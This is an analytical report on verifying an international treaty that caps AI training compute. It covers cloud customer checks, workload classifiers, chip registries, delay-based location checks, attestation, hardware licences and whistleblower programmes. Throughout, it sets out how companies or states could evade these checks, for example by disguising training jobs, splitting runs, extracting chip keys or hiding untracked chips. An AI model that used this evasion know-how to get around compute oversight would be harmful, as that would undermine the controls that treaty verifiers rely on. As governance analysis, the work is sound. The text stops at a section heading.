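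Recent research shows that encrypted traffic reveals more than people might expect, but this research is about using AI models, not training them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, reviews several results. One benchmark reported 97.7 percent accuracy, averaged across the models, in identifying which model produced the traffic. In another study, researchers used the sizes of the encrypted pieces to recover 27 percent of a chatbot's replies and infer the topic of 53 percent. There seems to be no comparable published test for distributed training, which sends large blocks of data at long intervals and may look much like a backup. Rahman says more research is needed, though he expects it to favour evaders.

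Barnett is more open to the idea. He suggests that governments could enlist internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but accepts that competent adversaries might evade detection. This seems a fair assessment. Monitoring might catch a careless company, though other measures probably would too.

Traffic records might be more useful once a tip has led inspectors to one site. Its connections could lead them to others, so they would no longer have to search the records of millions of innocent customers. The evader could try to hide these connections too, but would have to do so at every site for as long as the training run lasted.

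Traffic monitoring does not slow connections, but it analyses everyone's communications. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that methods that can infer the topic of a conversation come close to reading it. A search limited to the contacts of a known site would be much easier to justify. Neither kind of search is likely to help against a state programme, because the providers that hold the records answer to the government under suspicion.

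### What cloud companies know about their customers

A cloud company has far better information than an internet provider. It knows which chips a customer rented and for how long, and it usually knows who paid. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies use this information as banks do, by verifying large customers' identities, keeping records and reporting high-risk customers to the government. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which converts easily into FLOP. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a customer would need roughly 281,000 chip-hours to reach the draft treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP. A company could send warnings as a customer approached the limit, without looking at code or data.

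Customer checks matter because renting is probably the cheapest way to break the ban. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, those chip-hours would cost about $560,000, around a third of the $1.6 million that Rahman estimates for buying and hiding the hardware. Without customer checks, an evader would have little reason to buy and hide chips.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea further, describing cloud companies as potential record keepers and verifiers for regulators, and as enforcers, because they can cut off customers who break the rules. The companies already have most of the data this would require, and that data is not confidential.

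Until recently, American cloud companies had no binding duty to verify their customers or report on them, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, and this came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* recounts. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best chips could apparently also rent them in data centres in neighbouring countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

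Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the amount at about 750 H100s. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of restricted companies. This should make front companies less useful.

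The rule shows that a government can impose customer checks far beyond its borders, but it would not enforce a limit on training. Whether it applies depends on the customer's nationality, so an American or European company could train a model of any size without triggering it. The threshold is also 47 times the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unregistered. A customer with 750 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 16 days.

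Customer checks intrude far less than traffic monitoring because they can be limited to people who rent a lot of computing power. When the US government first proposed such checks in 2024, however, a technology executive quoted in ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* predicted higher prices, a move to foreign data centres and the use of front companies. Another argument against restricting access, described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), is that renting out American chips gives Washington a view of what Chinese technology companies are doing. A customer turned away by an American cloud provider might switch to one that shares no information with Washington.

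### Telling training from other work

Billing records show how much computing a customer bought but not what the customer used it for. The draft treaty would allow a company to serve an existing model to the public but not to train a new one, and both activities may use the same number of chip-hours. Cloud companies would therefore need workload classifiers, programs that infer the type of job from measurements such as power use and network activity.

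Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the customers in those data had no reason to hide anything, and when he wrote in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested classifiers on deliberately disguised jobs. He adds that accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across several providers.

Rahman and Tajdari carried out such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They took nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals a customer's code or data. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and retraining their classifier to detect it. Across the whole collection, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged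 about 3 percent of other work as training.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on unfamiliar tricks by repeatedly leaving one family of disguises out of the training data and then testing on that family. It still detected at least 99.6 percent of the disguised jobs that used several chips. It did worst against evaders who had studied its previous version, detecting between 43 and 87 percent of their jobs. Evaders would need inside knowledge to do so well, and their advantage disappeared once the classifier had been trained on examples of the trick.

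The results are encouraging for cloud companies, but the experiments were small. They used about 117 chip-hours in total, on machines with at most eight chips, whereas a run that reached 10^24 FLOP in a month would use about 390 chips. Rahman and Tajdari also argue that training can never look quite like inference, because it takes about three times as much computation per token. This is true, but none of their nine readings is a count of tokens, so a monitor would not know how much energy to expect.

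Finding training also does not prove a violation. Most training on rented chips is small and lawful, so the cloud company would have to combine the classifier's result with billing records to see whether a customer was near the limit. This is easy when the customer runs one large job with one company.

### One run in 58 pieces

An analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, gives an example of how a customer might avoid the calculation. BLOOM, an openly released language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Ansari reports that a developer could, in theory, present this as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP each. Under the draft treaty, the whole run would need approval from inspectors, while each piece would be right at the threshold for that requirement. The developer could run the pieces one after another, passing the partly trained model from each to the next, or at the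 same time, with regular exchanges between them.

Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was not advancing fast enough to counter such splitting. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic. Their method has two steps:

1. Each cloud company compares every job with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as possible training.
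2. Someone then adds up all the training and possible training by the same customer. Jobs that follow one another count together, and so do simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, the customer faces an inspection.

For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, one proposal would screen individual jobs from 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times lower, to catch larger runs that have been split into pieces. It would also set a speed threshold low enough that a banned run kept below it would take at least three or four years.

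The second step requires data that companies do not routinely pool. Each company would have to verify its customers and report large jobs to the others or to a central body. Seferis and Fist suggest using identifiers instead of names, and assume that fewer than ten companies in the world can host a frontier training run. They consider the politics harder than the technology, because American, European and Chinese authorities would have to agree on a common system.

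Seferis and Fist's case is an argument rather than an experiment, and it fits a limit of 10^26 much better than one of 10^24. If the speed threshold were set to reach the limit in three years, the higher limit would flag customers who continuously use more than about 1,070 H100s. The lower limit would flag anyone continuously using more than about 11, which is less than two standard servers. Job screening would start at 10^22, which 16 H100s reach in about a week. Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms because so few companies can afford frontier training, but many companies and universities can afford two servers, and far more than ten cloud companies could supply them.

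The method also depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same customer. As written, it examines one customer at a time, so it would miss a training run split among several front companies unless the identity checks had shown that the companies were connected.

Splitting training into simultaneous pieces creates another difficulty. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if the pieces exchange almost no data, but they consider this unlikely at the frontier, partly because the experiments they cite involved models of at most a billion parameters. The Covenant-72B project has since trained a model more than 70 times as large. Each participant sent roughly 140 gigabytes a day, which a cloud company could easily measure. However, many lawful customers presumably send as much, so the detector would have to consider where the data went as well as how much was sent.

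Pooling the data would be the most intrusive part of cloud monitoring because it would show when each large customer was training and on what scale, which is information rivals would want. Sending the data to a central body seems safer than having competing companies exchange it directly. Ansari notes that rules on transferring personal data between Europe and the United States add legal complications. In the United States, a cloud company that monitored customers on the government's orders might also count as the government's agent, which would make the monitoring subject to constitutional limits on searches.

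### Why owners are out of reach

All the cloud measures depend on the developer renting chips from another company. They don't cover developers who own their chips, which Ansari lists as the main gap in billing records. The hidden networks that Rahman models consist entirely of purchased hardware, so customer checks would not apply to them. These measures are useful because they force a company that wants to break the limit to buy chips, which costs more and creates purchase records.

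Most states with the resources for a secret programme would own their chips or use a domestic cloud company that they could order to keep quiet. Cloud monitoring would catch a government only if it rented chips abroad. The government would then be in much the same position as a private customer, because the cloud company would answer to another government.

Classifiers could in principle work on chips that a state owns and has declared. But the state controls all the software on the machines and could falsify the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need hardware that prevents tampering.

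A power meter outside the owner's control might avoid that problem. Large training runs alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, which draws less power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar to follow this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, testing a site every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day. With a full day of readings and a much stricter limit on false alarms, the method still detected at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise the paper found. In small experiments, that disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent.

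Kimpson and colleagues did not have measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector. But if the results hold up, inspectors could check a declared government data centre without trusting its staff or reading anything on its machines. They would need access to the site's power supply, so the method would not help with a secret one.

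## What can chip registries, location checks and attestation prove?

Cloud companies and power meters at declared data centres cannot monitor a secret site, but the site still needs chips, so a treaty body could track those. A registry would show who holds a chip, a location check roughly where it is, and attestation what it is running. Location checks and attestation both depend on the registry, because nobody can check a chip without knowing that it exists.

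### Who holds the chip

In a chip registry, the manufacturer would enter each AI chip under a unique identifier, and every later holder would report buying, moving, selling or destroying it. Rahman credits the idea to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald for catching chip smugglers. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. Those materials are radioactive and can set off a detector at a border, but a crate of chips looks like any other electronics.

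The identifier has to be hard to copy, or a smuggler could give a stolen chip the number of a scrapped one. Ansari mentions physical unclonable functions, which derive an identifier from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, but says their security needs more research.

A registry could count new chips as they leave the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, according to Ansari. For chips already sold, Scher and colleagues propose reconstructing the record from several years of sales data held by chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and by server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They expect that even classified government programmes got their chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors could check samples of these records. Customs data can also show which countries smugglers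 ship through.

This narrow supply chain is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Another is that distributed training lets many small sites replace a large one, which makes them harder to find but takes more hardware. Rahman's 10^25 FLOP network needs 544 chips, nearly three times as many as a single cluster would, and the evader has to hide all of them from the registry.

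A chip registry helps more against large training runs than small ones. For example, if the world had ten million AI chips and the registry accounted for 99.9 percent of them, 10,000 would be missing. That is far fewer than the roughly 75,000 in Rahman's 10^26 network, but enough for 18 networks of 544 chips, or for more than 300 of the two-site networks that reach 10^24 with 32 chips. Rahman's rating of High against companies seems right for the large networks but too generous for the small ones.

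### Chips that are already missing

A registry would be missing many chips from the start. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 is more than the largest network in Rahman's cost table would need.

A recent prosecution suggests how large a single operation can be. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026). At Rahman's prices, that sum would buy about 60,000 H100s installed in servers. The number of chips may be lower, because the charges are unproven and the goods probably included newer, more expensive chips. But Ansari quotes Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, who reported in 2025 that most assessments consider the diversion "relatively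 small and insignificant". Both accounts could be correct, since a leak that hardly affects the balance of computing power between two countries could still supply every hidden network in this comparison.

A treaty could still cover chips smuggled into China in breach of American law. Many of them are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres. If China joined the treaty, it could order the holders to register their chips, and it might persuade the US to drop cases against those who did.

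Uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips is a worse problem than the chips themselves. To check a state's declaration, other states need an independent figure to compare it with, and sales records don't show where a chip goes after a smuggler buys it. China could declare 200,000 smuggled H100s or 800,000, and either number would fit outsiders' estimates. It could leave tens of thousands of chips out of its declaration without contradicting any record abroad. This is probably the best reason for rating a registry lower against states than against companies.

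### Where the chip is

A registry entry shows who last declared a chip, and the chip may since have moved. A location check tests this remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret stored in the hardware, and sends the result back. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and notes how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay puts a ceiling on the distance:

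*d* ≤ *c* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light (about 300 kilometres per millisecond), *t* is the time between question and answer, and *p* is the shortest time the chip needs to sign.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's signed answer after 4 milliseconds, and signing takes at least 1 millisecond. The signals spent at most 3 milliseconds travelling there and back, so the chip is within 450 kilometres. It can't be in Sanya, on the southern Chinese island of Hainan, because Sanya is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and a round trip would take at least 13 milliseconds.

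An evader can add delay but cannot remove it, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but never nearer. This makes the method harder to fool than satellite positioning, where a false signal can place a receiver anywhere. A slow answer proves very little, because the network may be busy. Using servers in several directions can narrow the chip's possible location to the area where their circles overlap. A verifier might also tighten the estimate by assuming that the signals went through optical fibre, at about two thirds of the speed of light, but an evader with a faster radio link could then make the chip appear nearer than it is.

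Remote location checks depend on the chip's private key staying secret. If someone extracts the key, a small device near the server could answer in the chip's place while the chip is used in another country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as the main security problem with remote location checks.

Brass and Aarne, whose 2024 study both Rahman and Ansari rely on, estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for this method, and that setting them up and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million. That is less than the cost of Rahman's cheapest hidden network.

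Location checks are also imprecise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers more than four times the area of Singapore. Such a limit is unsurprising, since an uncertainty of a tenth of a millisecond in the signing time makes the distance uncertain by 15 kilometres.

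An accuracy of 20 miles is usually good enough for export controls, because officials need to know which country a chip is in, but inspectors enforcing a treaty on training would need to know which building. Someone could move 16 chips from a declared data centre to a rented office across town, and the chips would still pass the location check. Rahman writes that location checks on enough chips "would preclude distributed training", because the authorities could track down the sites. But with an accuracy of 20 miles, they would have a district to search and would need other evidence to find the building.

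A careful evader would more likely stop the chips from responding at all. Rahman expects the authorities to notice if many chips stopped responding, but chips also stop responding when they break. He cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a million chips would produce about 480 failures a day. Technicians can presumably repair most of these, but the 544 chips of a 10^25 network could still go missing over a few months without standing out from ordinary failures. Location checks therefore need the draft treaty's rule that a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. Without it, an evader could report the chips as scrap.

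### Tracking software and the American bills

Nvidia has begun to use a version of this method. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

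According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on each server collects readings without changing anything and sends them to an Nvidia service. The system supports the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, and the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Nvidia says it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly the low estimate of the number smuggled into China. The company also plans to visit customers after delivery. It has not said when it will enforce the requirement or exactly how auditors will verify locations.

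The software mainly helps customers who want to prove they are obeying the rules. A smuggler would not install it, and Nvidia would then have to notice the missing reports and act on them. Still, the software weakens the claim that tracking is impractical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Some of the bill's supporters also have a financial interest, as three companies that wrote to Congress in its favour develop location technology.

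That bill, the Chip Security Act, is close to becoming law. The Senate included it and two other bills in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval the bills needed agreed to put all three in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed the annual defence bill every year for half a century. The Senate has also passed a separate bill that would reward people who report export violations.

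The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the department a year to impose the requirement and let it accept periodic audits at the customer's site instead of signals from the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, quotes this version in a critical post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), and objects that a customer who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. The department would get another two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030.

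If the final text follows that version, it would help a future treaty less than its name suggests. It covers chips that leave the United States or move between or within foreign countries, but a treaty would also have to cover the very large number that stay in American data centres. The text would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman regrets that the record is optional, because it could later support treaty verification. Such a record would be the start of a registry, but China would have little reason to trust it because it would belong to a single government.

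### What a declared chip is doing

Knowing that a chip is in a declared data centre does not rule out a banned training run there. Attestation is meant to close this gap. On an H100, it works roughly as follows:

1. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip during manufacture.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, carries Nvidia's signature, and refuses to run anything else.
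3. The chip produces a report on its firmware and settings and signs it with its own key.
4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the report with a list of approved versions.

The signed report is good evidence that a genuine chip started in an approved state, but it does not show whether the chip was then used to answer customers' questions or to train a model. To show that, the report would also have to cover the program. Chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. If the report covered a program running there, a developer could in principle prove that a run stayed below a FLOP limit without revealing the model or the data. Ansari says this use still requires research, and cites a 2024 assessment that nobody could yet verify workloads in detail without seeing the customer's code or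 data.

Attestation is harder for large runs because they use many chips. Ansari reports that confidential computing, Nvidia's name for this protection, did not yet work across several GPUs, but he relies on earlier research on the H100 generation. Nvidia has since advertised it for a whole rack of 72 Vera Rubin chips. A frontier run would still involve hundreds of racks, and somebody would have to combine their reports into one account of the job. However, even a single rack matters for the draft treaty's limit because, by Rahman's figures, a 72-chip rack of the older Blackwell generation equals about 164 H100s, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 71 days.

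Inspectors can also check the work afterwards. The developer's chips save snapshots of the model at intervals during training, and inspectors repeat the computation between a few of them to see whether it leads from one to the next. They would need to do this on a cluster that both sides trust, because the snapshots contain the model. Ansari notes that the existing schemes are not provably secure.

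Inspectors would then add up the chip-hours they had verified and ask whether the rest could hide a violation. Under the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, even a small remainder could. Suppose they verify 99 percent of the chip-hours at a data centre with 10,000 H100s. The unverified 1 percent is equivalent to 100 chips working full time, which would reach the limit in 117 days. At a site ten times as large, inspectors would have to verify 99.9 percent of the chip-hours to leave the same amount unverified. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, those 100 chips would take a hundred times as long to reach it.

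Chip registries, location checks and attestation provide no evidence about undeclared chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the search for them as a separate task. An H100 hidden from verifiers will run any program its owner loads, and they won't know to request a report from it.

### Meters, licences and bandwidth limits

Chip designers could add features that depend less on the owner's cooperation. The simplest is a meter that counts operations. H100s already contain counters for operations, memory use and data transfers, but engineers designed them to help find faults, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari considers them suitable for companies that cooperate but weak against anyone else.

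He describes two stronger designs. One scatters thousands of security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The other puts a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that erases the processor's secrets if anyone opens it. This processor monitors every instruction and data transfer. It would be easier to protect than scattered blocks, but it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

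*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version of the enclosed processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The processor's inventors say that making it highly secure against physical attacks could take several years. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured either design or tested it against such attacks. The two-year estimate is probably for a version that could withstand tampering by companies.

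A location check can only raise an alarm when a chip goes silent, but a time-limited licence would also slow or stop the chip. The chip would need a new signed permit at regular intervals to keep running at full speed. In a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, an unlicensed GPU would drop to 1 percent of its normal speed. If each licence covered 30 days of full use, a stolen H100 could perform at most 2.6 × 10^21 operations before it slowed down. An evader would have to steal about 390 freshly licensed chips to reach 10^24 operations.

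Designers could also restrict communication between chips. Under a "fixed set" rule, chips would exchange data quickly within an approved group, or pod, and only slowly with anything outside it. Rahman says this would block the exchanges that distributed training needs, but that depends on where the limit is set. One proposal, which began with a request for comment from the US Commerce Department, would allow up to 1 gigabyte a second outside the pod. That is 80 times the speed of the 100-megabit line that Rahman gives his evader, so the limit would not slow the hidden network.

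A much lower limit might work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a pod of 128 chips with just enough external bandwidth to answer questions in text. But 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 91 days without communicating outside the pod. To enforce the draft treaty's limit, pods would need to have closer to 16 chips, which would make it harder to run the largest existing models.

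### Why the ratings fall for states

The owner of a chip has physical access to it and can attack it. How far the attack can go depends on which of Ansari's three kinds of adversary the owner is.

Commercial firms would mostly attack the software, perhaps by trying to modify firmware or exploit a mistake in how the chip checks a licence. Signed firmware and secure start-up, which the best chips already have, address most of these attacks. But these features were designed for clouds where several customers share a machine, and they do not protect the GPU from someone who uses tools to tamper with it physically.

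Well-resourced groups in countries whose governments don't interfere could attack the hardware. They might work out a chip's key by measuring its power consumption while it signs, or make it accept an expired licence by briefly disturbing the voltage. The equipment is commercially available. Ansari doubts that each small security block, with 40,000 transistors, has enough room for defences against such attacks. Researchers also repeatedly broke into Intel's SGX, an earlier and well-known trusted execution environment, which is another reason for caution.

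States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and even rewire its circuits with an ion beam. Ansari finds it reassuring that this work does not scale, since altering thousands of chips one by one would be implausible even for a state. But the number of chips a state would need to alter depends on the compute threshold. Rahman's 10^24 run needs only 32 chips, which a good laboratory could presumably manage, and even the 544 needed for 10^25 may be feasible.

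Ansari worries more about the supply chain. An intelligence service that inserted a hidden weakness during design, manufacture or packaging would compromise every chip in a production run. This would be a problem for both sides of a US–China treaty, because Chinese officials would have to trust reports from American-designed chips and American officials would have to trust reports from Huawei's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with on-chip verification. It suggests using open designs that both sides can study, and scanning finished chips to confirm that they match those designs. It also describes devices outside the chip, such as network taps, that the two sides could vet together.

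Since no chip can withstand a determined state, Ansari proposes a more modest standard, borrowed from nuclear inspection. Breaking a chip's protection should cost companies and other groups more than obeying the rules, and a state that breaks it should leave traces that inspectors can find later. A damaged seal or a rewired circuit would be evidence of cheating even if nobody could reconstruct what the chip had computed.

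Whether inspectors would find the traces is a question of sampling. If a state has altered *k* of its *N* declared chips, and inspectors dismantle *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every altered one is about

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

If 544 of 100,000 declared chips were altered, inspectors would have to dismantle about 420 for a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. At $25,000 a chip, that would cost about $10 million, which two great powers could easily afford. If only 32 were altered, inspectors would have to dismantle about 7,000, at a cost of about $175 million. Evidence of tampering is therefore a reasonable standard for violations well above the draft's limit but a poor one for violations near it. It also works only if inspectors can reach the altered chips. A state with its own chip factories could leave chips off the register from the start and would not need to tamper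 with any. Rahman's Medium rating against states seems defensible when good sales records back the registry, but too high when the state makes its own chips.

### How long replacement would take

Ansari's scale includes two intermediate ratings: "near-term" for mechanisms that need engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" for plausible mechanisms with no working prototype.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Does it affect a hidden chip? | Ansari's class |
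|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of trade data | Reveal smuggling routes | Partly | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Show who last declared a chip | No | Near-term |
| Location checks in software | Limit how far away a chip can be | Only by noting its silence | Near-term |
| Attestation with existing features | Confirm a genuine chip and approved firmware | No | Near-term |
| Attestation of whole workloads | Show what a declared chip computed | No | Requires R&D |
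| On-chip meter | Count a chip's operations | Only if someone reads it | Requires R&D |
| Time-limited licence in hardware | Slow or stop an unlicensed chip | Yes | Requires R&D |
| On-chip bandwidth limit | Isolate small groups of chips | Yes | Speculative |

Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence to all customers in May 2026, a month after Ansari's paper, so software location checks have arguably moved up one maturity class for owners who cooperate. All the mechanisms that would directly disable or isolate a hidden chip are in the two least mature classes.

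They would also have to be in the chip when it leaves the factory, or in an enclosure around it. Rahman sees no way to add location checks to many existing chips either, but Scher and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They would bundle tracking with security updates, so that owners who refused tracking would also lose the updates. They accept that owners could still refuse and that a state could defeat the system. Because distributed training can mix different kinds of chips, an evader could also openly use tracked chips up to the permitted size and secretly add old, untracked ones.

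Ansari allows four years for new mechanisms to spread, presumably because owners now replace their chips as better ones appear. At the current rate of improvement, a dollar buys 3.5 times as much computing after four years. Under the treaty, if hardware improved by 6 percent a year as Rahman assumes, a dollar would buy only about 1.3 times as much, and owners would have far less reason to replace their chips. If the treaty did slow hardware improvement, untracked chips would therefore stay in use longer, unless governments bought them back.

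Waiting is risky because the power to require new features will fade as China builds its own chip industry. Ansari roughly estimates that this power will last until some time between 2032 and 2036. He allows six to eight years or more in total, so if development started now, the process would end at about the time this power ran out.

### Burden and the power to switch chips off

Rahman rates the burden of a registry with location checks as Low, which seems fair for most companies. They already keep inventories of equipment that costs $25,000 a unit, and a chip can answer a timing signal in a fraction of a second. The poor accuracy of location checks also gives owners a little privacy, since the signal reveals a chip's district but not its address.

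The greater risk is that a government might use the records for other purposes. Ansari cites a warning from Sastry and colleagues that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry. A list of everyone with serious computing power could help a government control who builds AI, and it could also help thieves. Nvidia's software raises a related concern because it sends data from customers' servers to an American company. A European cloud company might tolerate that to keep its supply of chips, but the Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept it for its own data centres. Attestation is more intrusive than a location check because it concerns the work itself, which may be a trade or military secret. Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in conflict.

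Licences deserve a much worse rating than Low, because whoever issues them can switch off the chips and, with them, the AI that hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on. The IAEA, by contrast, can inspect a reactor but cannot shut it down. Countries that import chips would be giving this power to the few that make them, at present mainly the United States. Ansari classes remote disablement as politically speculative for this reason. A technical fault at the licensing authority could also switch off the chips, just as a hostile decision could.

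One remedy is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that need several governments' approval to keep a chip running. If *k* of *n* governments must sign each renewal, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop a chip by refusing. With five governments and a simple majority, it takes three refusals to shut down another country's chips, so a single rival can't do it, and a government that wants to cheat can't renew its own licences without two others. With only the United States and China, the rule must require either both signatures or just one. If both must sign, each can switch off the other's data centres at will. If one signature is enough, a government that wants to cheat can renew its own licences.

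## Do whistleblowers, inspections and financial intelligence expose states as well as companies?

Informants, inspectors and financial investigators can help find hidden chips that do not respond to location checks. They rely on people who bought or installed the chips and know where they are, and on the records those people leave. A treaty could use these methods from its first day, but a government that shields an evader can obstruct most of them.

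### Rewards, protection and a safe way to report

A whistleblower programme gives insiders a reason to report a violation and protects them afterwards. The usual model is the programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Since 2010 it has offered informants between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties the agency collects with their help, and according to Scher it has paid them more than $2 billion in total. Informants received about $600 million in 2023 alone, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, so their reports must have contributed to at least $2 billion in penalties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which three informants revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle in 2016,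 and the three received $83 million, or 20 percent.

A share of the penalty would be a weaker incentive in a case about AI training. If a court fined the owner of Rahman's cheapest hidden network the $1.6 million price of its hardware, the informant would get between $160,000 and $480,000, which some AI engineers earn in a year. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, so an SEC-style award for one violation could not exceed $300,000. An evader that had spent everything on chips might be unable to pay a fine, and nobody could collect one from a foreign ministry. A treaty body would probably have to pay fixed rewards from its own budget.

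Scher and colleagues leave payments to whistleblowers out of their draft treaty. They mention payments as an option, but expect some people to see them as paying citizens to betray their own countries. The draft instead protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who make reports, as well as relatives whom a report puts at risk. States would have to prevent retaliatory dismissals, threats, prosecutions and travel bans, and confidentiality agreements that forbid a protected report would be void. Punishing an informant would itself violate the treaty.

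States would also offer asylum to informants and their families, as the United States has done before. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to weapons scientists and other specialists from the former Soviet Union. Nuclear inspection has no equivalent, and Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the nuclear treaty or the IAEA's rules would protect an informant from government retaliation.

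Asylum helps only people who can get a message out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the usual tools for anonymous communication fail when a state has put its employees under video surveillance or tampered with their computers. It suggests that employers regularly send staff to a nearby office that foreign verifiers control. Every visit would last the same time, so nobody could tell who had talked. Staff could also check their employer's declarations against what they knew. This seems workable for a declared AI company with a few thousand employees. It would be much harder at the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000, and it would not reach a secret laboratory, whose staff would be undeclared.

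*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and estimates that states could set one up in less than a year. These judgements don't cover how many people would use such a programme.

### What the law offers informants now

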